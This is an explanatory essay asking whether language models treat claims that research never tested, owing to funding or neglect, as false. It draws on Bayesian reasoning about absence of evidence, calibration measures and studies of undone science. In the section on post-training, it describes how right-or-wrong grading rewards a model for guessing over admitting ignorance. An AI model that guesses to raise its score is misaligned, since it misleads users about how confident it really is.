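# Do calibrated language models inherit the blind spots of research funding?

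## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. Many people now ask these models factual questions, and developers try to make the answers calibrated, meaning that a model's confidence in a claim matches the chance that the claim is true. For scientific claims, much of the information available to a model comes from published research. Some questions have thousands of studies, while others have none because no funder paid for the work or no researcher took it up. Some of the claims that nobody has studied are true. The question is whether language models give unstudied claims too little weight by treating the absence of a study as if it were a study that found nothing.

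### One untested claim

Chloronitramide anion forms in tap water when chloramines, a common class of disinfectant, break down. One example claim is that drinking it for years at current levels harms people.

Chemists first detected the compound about 45 years ago but identified it only in 2024. Thornhill, Laszakovits and colleagues (2026), in *Chloronitramide Anion Quantitation in Tap Waters by Ion Chromatography*, cite a survey that found it in all 40 samples of chloramine-treated US tap water, at a median of 23 micrograms per litre. Their own samples reached about 315 micrograms per litre. The US legal limit is 80 micrograms per litre for trihalomethanes, a regulated group of disinfection byproducts, but 1,000 for chlorite, another byproduct, so the concentration alone does not show whether there is a danger. In January 2026 the compound's toxicity was "currently unknown", and laboratory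 tests were under way. About 113 million people in the United States receive chloramine-treated water, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Research Collaboration Identifies Previously Unknown Chemical Compound in Drinking Water* (2024). The agency is also concerned because the compound is similar to chemicals of known toxicity.

A model asked about the claim might answer "there is no evidence for this", "this is false" or "this has not been tested".

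The answer "there is no evidence" is nearly accurate, since no toxicity study reports harm and the resemblance to known toxic compounds is only weak evidence. But people also say this about a drug that has failed in five large trials, so a reader cannot tell which situation it describes. The answer "this is false" is unsupported. "This has not been tested" is correct, but it leaves open how likely the harm is.

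A fuller answer would add a rough probability, usually starting from the base rate, which is the share of claims of a given kind that are true, before considering evidence about a particular one. If toxicologists had tested 100 similar byproducts and found 20 of them harmful at tap-water levels (these numbers are invented), 20% would be a sensible starting point for the next one, and chemists could adjust it based on the compound's structure. A model that put the figure at 2% because no study has reported harm would be making the error at issue here.

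How far silence should lower the 20% depends on coverage, the probability that someone did an adequate study of the claim and published the result. For chloronitramide, coverage must have been close to zero before 2024 because chemists had not yet isolated the compound. The lack of reported harm therefore carried almost no information about whether it was harmful.

### Undone science and neglected topics

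The obstacle in that case was mainly technical, but often it is the choice of what to study. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although social movements or civil society groups often judge it worth doing. The term therefore applies only when somebody wants the work done. A neglected topic has little research relative to its importance or to comparable topics, whether or not anyone complains.

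WellBeing International, an animal and environmental welfare organisation, contrasts an estimate of 350,000 registered chemicals with an earlier one of 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals in world commerce, of which about 6,000 make up more than 99% of the volume. The European Union's chemical safety law, REACH, requires extensive toxicity data for substances that companies make or import in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year, and less data for smaller quantities. This is a defensible way to spend a testing budget, since fewer people are likely to be exposed to a rare chemical. But a shortage of data on a low-volume chemical then mostly reflects its tonnage, and is little evidence of whether the chemical is safe.

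### How a model learns

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large collection of text. The network usually predicts each fragment of text from the fragments before it, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting base model as an approximation of the distribution of language in the training text. Pretraining rewards resemblance to that text but does not label sentences true or false. If the text contains nothing about a claim, the model can only generalise from what the text contains about related claims.

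Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even when every training sentence is correct. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of sorting candidate answers into valid and invalid. They prove that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the sorting task when there are far fewer valid answers than plausible wrong ones. In their main example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

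The bound does not carry over directly to untested claims. A birthday is arbitrary because nothing else about a person predicts it, and a question about it has 364 wrong answers. But similar chemicals offer clues to whether an untested one is toxic, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A model therefore has something to reason from when asked about an untested chemical, and we can ask whether it reasons well.

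The second stage, post-training, trains the base model to answer questions. Developers may fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or have it produce answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). Often one aim is to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a date averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

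Developers also write honesty norms, which are rules about what a model may assert and how it should express doubt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own in *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" and to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge. Read literally, this does not permit Claude to call an untested claim false, but "sound reasoning" allows it to use a base rate. Training may not make Claude follow that reading, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

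### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often claims held with that confidence turn out true. If it makes 100 claims with 70% confidence, about 70 of them should be true. If 90 are true, the model was underconfident, and if 50 are true, it was overconfident.

The Brier score puts a number on a set of probabilities. For each claim, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and square it. The score is the average of the squares, and lower is better. Here are three invented claims, the last of which a later study has settled:

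| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-studied drug lowers blood pressure | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A well-studied supplement prevents colds | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A chemical, unstudied at the time, harms people | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The squares add up to 0.91, so the score is about 0.30. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so one bad miss on the chemical outweighed two good judgments. If the model had put the chemical at 0.4, the score would have been about 0.15.

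One true claim that a model rated at 10% does not prove bias, because one in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated model rates at 10% will be true. Showing bias would take a large set of untested claims that the model rated at about 10%, and later studies that confirmed, say, 30 in every 100. Until such studies exist, there are no outcomes to compare with the model's probabilities, so the claims are left out of its calibration score.

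A model can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate its good answers from its bad ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that expected calibration error has the same problem. This common measure is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. An average can also hide a group of claims on which a model does badly.

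Then there is the matter of what to count as a model's confidence. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 openly available models and compared several candidates:

- **The probability the model assigns to an answer label.** After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, many models put nearly all the probability on one label whatever the question. Models from the French company Mistral were an exception.
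- **The percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is.** In instruction-tuned models this had no correlation with accuracy. High figures dominated.
- **How often the model reaches the same answer when it tries a question repeatedly.** This was the only well-calibrated measure of those they tested on long answers.

A finding that models give a claim a 5% probability means little unless we know where the 5% came from. The models in this benchmark had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

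The effect of post-training also depends on the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3.4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning made more answers correct, which by itself narrows the gap, but it did not fix the underlying fault in the confidence figures. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that, on mathematics problems, the training method also affects when a model's confidence is informative, whether before it starts reasoning, partway through, or at the end.

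All of these experiments use questions with known answers. A model whose confidence is reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another, and *CALIBER* (2026) tests for this. Training with its method on mathematics also improved calibration on general trivia and graduate-level science, though errors remained. Questions that nobody has answered are further from the training data than the trivia and science questions were.

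### Four questions in one

The charge that models inherit the blind spots of research funding joins together several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Is the record skewed?** To answer this, one compares the amount of research on topics of similar importance and asks why the gaps exist. The reason matters. If researchers skip a claim because it is implausible, their silence is some evidence against it. If they skip it because no one would pay, it is not.
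2. **Do models know less where the record is thin?** A model knows a fact, for this purpose, if it reliably answers questions about it correctly. Researchers can sort facts by how often they appear in training text and see whether accuracy falls for the rare ones.
3. **Do models give true claims there too low a probability?** This is the hardest part to test, because it takes claims that were untested when the model learned and that someone has since settled.
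4. **Does their wording turn "untested" into "false"?** Here the evidence is the answers themselves, set against what was on record at the time.

Even if the answers to the first two questions are yes, the answer to the third may be no. A model with almost no information about a topic may still assign claims about it a fair base rate. Models could also be too ready to believe unchecked claims, rather than too ready to doubt them, so a useful test must be able to detect either error. A model's wording can also mislead when its probabilities are reasonable. For example, it may internally put the probability of harm at a reasonable 20% but write "there is no evidence of harm", which many readers will take to mean the water is safe.

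### Underweighting, invention and admitted ignorance

When a model meets a claim that nobody has tested, three outcomes are easy to confuse.

Underweighting means giving the claim a lower probability than the evidence and the coverage of its topic justify. The model underweights harm from chloronitramide when it puts the probability at 2% and comparable chemicals suggest 20%. The question is only about underweighting.

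Confident invention means producing specific, false details. A model might describe a nonexistent rat study of chloronitramide. The made-up study could report harm or no harm, so invention is not inherently biased against neglected claims. In a real case, Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

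The remaining possibility is that the model answers that it has no information or that no one has done the study. Such an answer does not suggest that the claim is false, but it can be unhelpful, and a model could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Ordinary test results often cannot separate the three. Under right-or-wrong grading, an invented study, an unjustified "no" and an honest "I don't know" all score zero, so any of them could explain low accuracy on a neglected topic. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because the answer key omits it, and that the failure alone does not reveal its cause. The paper also notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, since models reproduce common human misconceptions. If people habitually write "there is no evidence" when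 they mean "this is false", a model could learn to do the same without evaluating the claim.

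## When missing evidence counts against a claim

Astronomers once searched for Vulcan, a planet that would have explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit. They found nothing and concluded that it did not exist. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, use this case to argue that a failed search justifies disbelief if the method was sound and the searchers could reasonably expect to find something had the claim been true. Nobody could have run such a search for harm from chloronitramide before chemists identified it in 2024, so the lack of evidence until then did not count against the claim that it causes harm. Most claims fall between these two cases, and a short calculation shows how much doubt missing evidence justifies.

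### The coverage rule

Suppose a claim has a prior of 30%, meaning we would give it a 30% chance of being true before looking at the published research on it. Let s be its coverage. Suppose also that an adequate study reports an effect with probability 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.05 if it is not.

If the claim is true, a positive report appears only when somebody studies the claim and the study picks up the effect, which has probability 0.8s. The probability of no positive report is therefore 1 − 0.8s. If the claim is false, a positive report can appear only by mistake, and the probability of seeing none is 1 − 0.05s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the silence bears on the claim:

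(1 − 0.8s) / (1 − 0.05s)

A ratio of 1 means that silence is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more silence counts against the claim. Multiplying the prior odds (0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43) by the ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back to a probability. At a coverage of 0.5, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.975, or about 0.62, which lowers the odds to about 0.26 and the probability from 30% to 20.9%.

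| Coverage | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability after silence (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 8.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 20.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 29.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% |

The ratio cannot fall below 0.21 here because the formula allows for only one study, and that study misses a fifth of real effects. If five independent trials of this quality all found nothing, the ratio would be much lower, and the claim's probability would fall from 30% to about 0.02%. The blog post *Absence of Evidence* gives an extreme example: if explorers would have had a 99% chance of finding unicorns had any existed, their failure to find any is 100-to-1 evidence against unicorns.

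A reader who assumes a coverage of 0.5 for every topic will give every claim without a positive report a 20.9% chance of being true. That is too low for a neglected claim, which should be at 29.2%, and more than twice the right figure for a well-studied one. In a collection split evenly between the two, these errors can cancel out and leave the reader perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose there are 1,000 claims with coverage 0.95 and 1,000 with coverage 0.05, and 300 in each group are true. About 739 of the well-studied claims get no positive report, and 72 of those are true. About 986 of the neglected claims get no positive report, and 288 of those are true. In total, 360 of the 1,725 claims without a positive report are true, which matches the reader's estimate of 20.9%.

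If nothing distinguished the neglected topics from the others, nobody could do better than 20.9%. The reader errs only by ignoring available information about who has studied what.

A positive report also has to reach the reader. Suppose a claim has a coverage of 0.95, but the reader would come across only 30% of the positive reports in that field. Effective coverage is then 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285, and seeing no positive report should lower the probability only from 30% to 25.1%. The same applies to a language model when its training text leaves out much of a field's literature, or when it has learned little from the part included.

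### Studies too small to find anything

The figure of 0.8 is also an assumption, and it is far too high for many real studies. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result was not statistically significant. They criticize published trials that had too few patients. They cite a review of 71 "negative" trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

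One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The trial needed 1,800 patients, according to a sample size calculation, but had only 100. That gave it a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the treatments really differed by a clinically important amount. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

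If that 5% replaces the 0.8 in the formula, with s = 1 because the trial certainly took place, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1. The trial was as likely to come out "not significant" if the treatments differed by that much as if they did not differ at all, so the result is no evidence either way. Coverage therefore counts only adequate studies, and a topic with a published trial can still have coverage close to zero.

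Many weak studies can also mislead a reader who merely counts how many reached statistical significance. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment, mostly with the drug streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five reached significance, but chance alone would have produced about one if the treatment had been useless. When pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results of individual trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value.

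### Whether silence is ever worth nothing

Yudkowsky (2007) defends the reverse of Altman and Bland's title with a short proof in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. If observing something would raise the probability of a claim, then failing to observe it must lower that probability, because the current probability is a weighted average of the two possible later ones. With a coverage of 0.5, a positive report would raise the probability of the example claim from 30% to 87%, so the absence of a report must lower it, in this case to 20.9%.

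The two titles contradict each other less than they seem to. Altman and Bland argue that a non-significant result does not establish that there is no difference. Yudkowsky agrees that absence of proof is not proof of absence, and adds that absence may be very weak evidence when a cause seldom leaves a trace, as with species that seldom leave fossils. The proof establishes the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes that the observation could have been made, meaning that s in the formula is above zero.

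Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, makes that condition explicit. If a bear has visited a cabin, there are probably tracks in the snow, so looking and finding none is evidence that no bear came. Someone who never looks has roughly zero chance of seeing tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none is equally likely in both cases and the argument fails. The argument also fails if a friend at the cabin always covers the tracks. Stephens applies the point to medicine. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none.

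Missing evidence can count against a claim even when nobody has looked for it, because people notice some things by accident. A commenter on *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if nobody had ever searched for Bigfoot, hikers might have run into one, so the lack of sightings is some evidence against it. Coverage should include this kind of accidental discovery. If a water contaminant killed people within a day, doctors would notice without any toxicology programme. They would be unlikely to notice a small rise in cancer after 30 years of drinking it. A lack of reported harm from an unstudied chemical is therefore some evidence against dramatic harm but almost none against slow or subtle harm.

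A harder problem is that s may be unknown. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" charitably, as meaning that absence is usually very weak evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies that the problem is a lack of agreement on how strong the evidence is. In an example they both use, an expedition digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species and finds none. How much this counts against the form's existence depends on the chance of missing it if it did exist. That chance depends on where the animals lived, what ate them and how often their remains fossilised, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of this. Finding a fossil doesn't raise the same problem, because everyone agrees that nobody can dig up a form that never existed.

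Strevens sets aside expeditions that have not reported back or whose truck broke down on the way, because they provide no evidence of absence. An unfunded study resembles an expedition whose truck broke down. But someone who only reads journals often cannot tell whether a dig found nothing and went unpublished or never took place.

The same disagreement arises over research coverage. If two scientists both start by giving a claim a 30% probability, but one assumes a coverage of 0.95 and the other 0.5, they end at 9.7% and 20.9%, and the missing evidence doesn't show which of them is right. Grant records, trial registries and publication counts can at least narrow the range of plausible values for coverage. Strevens is therefore too pessimistic, in the case of research funding, when he regards agreement on the direction of the evidence as worthless without some agreement on its size.

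In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer defends a different use of missing evidence. Scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even where they had little hope of finding any, and Brewer argues that this is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. On this view, a gap in the record is a reason to ask what caused it, whatever its effect on the probability of the claim.

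### When the truth affects who looks

The table assumes that researchers are equally likely to study a claim whether it is true or false. On that assumption, a reader who learns for certain that no study exists should stay at exactly 30%. But the people who choose research topics often have some idea of what a study would find, and when they do, the absence of a study is itself evidence about whether the claim is true.

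Suppose a company suspects which of its products are harmful and avoids paying for studies of them. A claim of harm is studied with probability 0.05 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. The probability that no study exists is therefore 0.95 for a true claim and 0.4 for a false one, a likelihood ratio of 2.375. Learning that nobody has studied the claim should raise its probability from 30% to 50.4%.

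Scientists who pursue promising ideas have the opposite effect. If they study true claims with probability 0.6 and false ones with probability 0.3, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and the lack of a study lowers the claim's probability to 19.7%. All these probabilities are invented, and in most fields both motives are present. A reader who does not know who decides what to study may be unable to tell even whether a missing study makes a claim more or less likely.

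The right probability also depends on exactly what the reader has observed. In the company example, a reader who knows only that there is no report of harm should assign a probability of 29.8%, almost where they started, because the question could have been avoided or a study could have found no harm. Checking the literature distinguishes these cases. The probability rises to 50.4% if there is no study and falls below 1% if there is an honest study that found no harm.

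An argument that missing evidence makes a claim more likely invites suspicion. Yudkowsky's main example is Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional hearing in February 1942. Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", taking it as evidence of a secret organisation waiting to strike. The objection is that sabotage would surely have convinced him of the same thing, and an event and its absence cannot both support the same claim.

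The company example passes this test because learning that a study exists, before reading its result, would lower the probability of harm from 30% to 3.4%. Anyone who argues that an industry leaves a chemical untested because it is dangerous should therefore find the announcement of a study reassuring. If they instead see it as further evidence of danger, they are repeating Warren's mistake.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post tries to defend Warren's reasoning by adding a third possibility. If angry individuals would have committed small acts of sabotage on their own, and only an organisation could have stopped them, total calm would be weak evidence of an organisation. The arithmetic is correct, but the commenter doubts that Warren would have taken small, scattered sabotage as a sign that no organisation existed.

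### Judging what one would have heard

Since John Locke, logic textbooks have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they do not. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that such textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form are good. "This drug is safe because no one has found any side effects" is reasonable after proper testing. The argument's strength depends on the prior and on how reliably the tests would have detected a problem. In their experiment, people responded to the amount of evidence, either one study or 50.

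Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, connect this to the closed-world assumption in computer science, under which some database programs treat any statement they cannot derive from their contents as false. The assumption is safe for a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed as stopping at Hatfield does not stop there. Other sources are only partly complete. Suppose that colleagues are planning a picnic, and the organiser says that Smith has not said he isn't coming. This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied yet, but it means that Smith is coming if everyone has replied. The share of colleagues who have replied corresponds to s.

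Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate arguments about a timetable, a library catalogue, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. How much the absence of a record persuaded students depended on the source. For the library, they were more convinced that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.2 on average) than that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). They seem to have considered what a catalogue normally records. The four topics differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that the pattern was caused only by how complete the records were.

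The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the everyday version of this reasoning, in work that includes the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions that Goldberg requires before such a belief can count as knowledge:

1. Some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
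2. That source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The person has met no such report.
5. The person would have come across the report if there had been one.

The first three conditions correspond roughly to s, and the fifth to the chance that a published report reaches the reader. In early 2026, chloronitramide met the first condition because toxicologists and a government agency were interested in it, but it did not meet the third because laboratory tests were still under way.

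Bayruns García's main example is Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s. A co-worker says that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the story out of the news. Jim's reasoning would be sound for news that the paper covers reliably, such as a sports team's move to another city. He wrongly expects equally reliable coverage of police stops, which is the same error as using an average s for everything.

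People can also trust this inference over a direct report. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls telling a well-informed friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard. He gave this more weight than Goldberg's report, though it was weak evidence because news outlets had paid the decline little attention.

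### The phrase "no evidence"

In December 2021 Scott Alexander published a post called "The Phrase 'No Evidence' Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A short follow-up, *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, gives an example from the next day, when the *Financial Times* used the phrase about whether the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was less lethal. By Alexander's account, this meant that one study of a complicated question had failed to find a statistically significant difference. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance that Omicron was less lethal at 72%. They lowered it to 63% when the study came out, and later raised it to 80%.

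The first drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, which is right for a study with only about a 37% chance of detecting a real difference, if the forecasters were reacting only to that study. A newspaper reader who took "no evidence" to mean "false" would have lowered their estimate much further, and in the wrong direction judging by the forecasters' later estimate.

*Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, published some months earlier, attributes the fault to ambiguity. "There is no evidence of Bigfoot" can mean that explorers searched for the creature and didn't find it, or that nobody searched. The post argues that a speaker should say "evidence of absence" in the first case. It also accuses people who use the vague phrase deliberately of presenting an unexamined question as an examined one.

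Several commenters rejected that diagnosis. One considered the phrase "no evidence" false, since reported sightings and footprints are evidence of Bigfoot, however poor. Another pointed out that most people do not use "evidence" in the technical sense and hear "no evidence" as "no proof". The best defence came from a commenter who argued that a speaker can use the phrase honestly after examining the reported sightings, finding them worthless and falling back on a very low prior.

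Saying "there is no evidence" works for Bigfoot because Bigfoot was so unlikely to begin with. If a listener starts out giving a claim a 30% chance, discarding worthless reports puts them back at 30%, and few people would take "there is no evidence" to mean "there is a three in ten chance".

Another post, *Heuristic*, suggests saying "no reason" instead of "no evidence". This would help with chloronitramide, because no study has reported harm from it, but its resemblance to known toxic compounds is a reason to suspect harm. The post also presents the argument that treating a claim as false until a carefully controlled study supports it may be crude, but is far better than what people did before.

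The stricter habit often makes sense as a rule for action. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without believing that it is useless, and Altman and Bland agree that doctors should usually wait for positive evidence before adopting a treatment. They question the same rule for threats to public health, where waiting leaves people exposed. Their examples from 1995 include pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of "mad cow disease" from cattle. They advise anyone who hears that there is no evidence that A causes B to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there is none, they would judge how important it is to get some by how serious the harm could be and how many people are exposed.

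## How research gets left undone

Research questions can go unstudied for several reasons. Funders may prefer other topics, or the instruments and data needed to answer a question may not exist. Scientists may avoid it because they expect it to damage their careers or because a law makes the subject risky. A regulator may reject the only kind of measurement that would answer it. All of these produce agenda bias, a skew in which questions researchers study rather than in the answers they reach. The reason a study is missing affects whether its absence counts against the claim it would have tested.

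### Four cases of undone science

Frickel and colleagues describe four cases, based mainly on interviews and fieldwork.

In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, called for an end to most industrial uses of chlorine. They argued that chlorinated chemicals such as DDT and PCBs had done so much damage that regulators should presume the whole class dangerous. They wanted chemists to develop alternatives, and companies to show that any chlorinated chemical they kept was essential and safe. US and Canadian regulators instead judged one substance at a time and restricted it only once research had shown harm. That approach depends on being able to test every substance, but campaigners put the number of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products in the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands, too many for any programme to test.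 Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science". The campaign ended in the mid-1990s after industry and both governments resisted it. A treaty signed in 2001 required countries to phase out twelve pollutants, all chlorinated. But negotiators chose each of them because its own hazards were well documented, so the list is weak evidence about the thousands of other chlorinated chemicals.

People who live beside refineries and chemical plants have often suspected that the emissions make them ill, and wanted research on it. From the mid-1990s environmental groups gave them "buckets", cheap samplers that collect air for a few minutes and can catch the peaks when a plant burns off gas or has an accident. Regulators who want a broad picture of air quality sample for 24 hours every sixth day. Laboratories analyse both kinds of sample by the same federal method, which gave the bucket results some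 credibility. But Louisiana's legal limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year. When activists reported in 2001 that benzene near one refinery was at 29 times the legal limit, they were comparing a few minutes of air with a long-term average, and state officials rejected such comparisons. The officials were right about the legal limit, but the residents wanted to know whether short peaks harm health, which averages cannot show. Shell began its own monitoring in the town of Norco in 2002, after residents had found high concentrations there, but it also focused on long-term averages.

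Research into the environmental causes of breast cancer met a subtler obstacle. Some campaigners wanted more of it, but few people in the movement's mainstream asked for it, even though no law or company stood in the way. The anthropologist Sahra Gibbon did fieldwork at a leading British breast cancer charity and interviewed more than 45 people. Most supporters raised money for genetic research and thought that scientists should choose the topics. One worried about "stepping on the toes of the scientists". Frickel and colleagues report only one hopeful development, a growing scientific interest in how genes and environment interact.

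In the last case, the scientists themselves wanted to do the research. The sociologist Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they had avoided as too contentious. Some wanted to test whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, but Alcoholics Anonymous's campaign for lifelong abstinence had made the idea taboo. Others avoided studies of needle exchanges, and one refused to work with primates for fear of animal rights activists. The interviews show the range of such experiences but don't measure how common they are, and a scientist may prefer to blame outside pressure for dropping an idea that was not very promising.

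By the time Frickel and colleagues wrote, no study had settled the original question in any of the four cases. The cases show how gaps arise, but not how often people who complain about a gap turn out to be right.

*Undone science and social movements* (2015), by the sociologist David Hess, one of Frickel's co-authors, classes undone science as a known unknown, meaning that somebody has noticed the gap. Frickel and colleagues also use a finer division by the sociologist Matthias Gross:

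- **Nonknowledge** is a known gap that people think worth filling.
- **Negative knowledge** is a known gap that people think dangerous or not worth filling.
- **Nescience** is a gap that nobody is aware of.

Campaigners can see a research gap as worth filling (nonknowledge) while scientists see the same gap as not worth pursuing (negative knowledge). Environmental causes of breast cancer are an example, since the dominant research networks and most of the breast cancer movement may have regarded them as not worth pursuing.

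### How much research should there be?

Showing that a topic gets too little research requires an estimate of how much it should get, which a simple count does not provide. In *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) analysed 95,415 articles published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 most cited health and biomedical journals. Of the most frequent terms, 40% concerned molecular biology and 1% concerned pathogens and carriers linked to recent epidemics. They attribute the pattern partly to drug companies. The 1% looks far too low after covid-19, but the count alone could not have shown that in 2018. Specialist journals on infectious disease may also have filled some of the gap.

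*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compares how much research attention human genes receive with two signs that a gene matters. One is that people rarely carry broken copies of it, which suggests that losing it does harm. The other is that genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of many people, have linked it to a disease or another trait. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least studied to show these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention. The comparison is rough, because sorting genes by attention guarantees a wide spread in attention and nobody knows how many papers an important gene deserves.

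Stoeger and colleagues are more convincing on why the imbalance exists. Their statistical model used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as how much of its protein cells make, to predict how many papers had been published about it. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the model's accuracy came from just 15 features, which scientists had long suspected of affecting how easily a gene can be studied with older laboratory methods. Some of the 15 measure how well people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, so the predictions reflected importance as well as convenience. Adding data on how much had been published about related genes in animals such as mice and flies raised the correlation to 0.87.

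Early choices also persisted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Twenty-seven percent of genes had never been studied in a full publication, although usable data for planning experiments already existed for 83% of those. Old instruments may explain why researchers first passed over these genes, but not why they still neglect them.

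For gun violence the yardstick was deaths. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, took 30 leading causes of death in the United States and fitted a line relating each cause's death rate to its federal research funding, with both on logarithmic scales. They fitted another line for publications. The lines give the amount of research that a cause with a given death rate typically receives:

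| Gun violence research, 2004–2015 | Predicted from deaths | Actual | Actual as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Gun violence had the fewest publications for its death rate of all 30 causes, and only falls had less funding.

This method takes what other causes of death get as the standard, whether or not that is justified. It also depends on accurate death counts. Stark and Shah pointed out that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but received 0.7% as much research funding. The news site The Trace (2017) reported that critics objected to this comparison. Death certificates recorded about 391,000 sepsis deaths over 11 years, but another government estimate put the toll at 168,000 to 381,000 in a single year. Stark conceded that motor vehicle accidents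 would have been a better comparison. They killed slightly more people than guns and had 44,710 publications, close to the number the line predicted. Miscounting sepsis deaths misplaces only one of 30 points, which is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Deaths and funding may be only weakly linked. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020), which looks at underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet, finds a correlation of 0.16 between deaths and federal research money. If the link is that weak, a large gap between a cause's actual funding and the amount predicted from its death toll is less surprising, though gun research was extreme even among the 30 causes that Stark and Shah compared.

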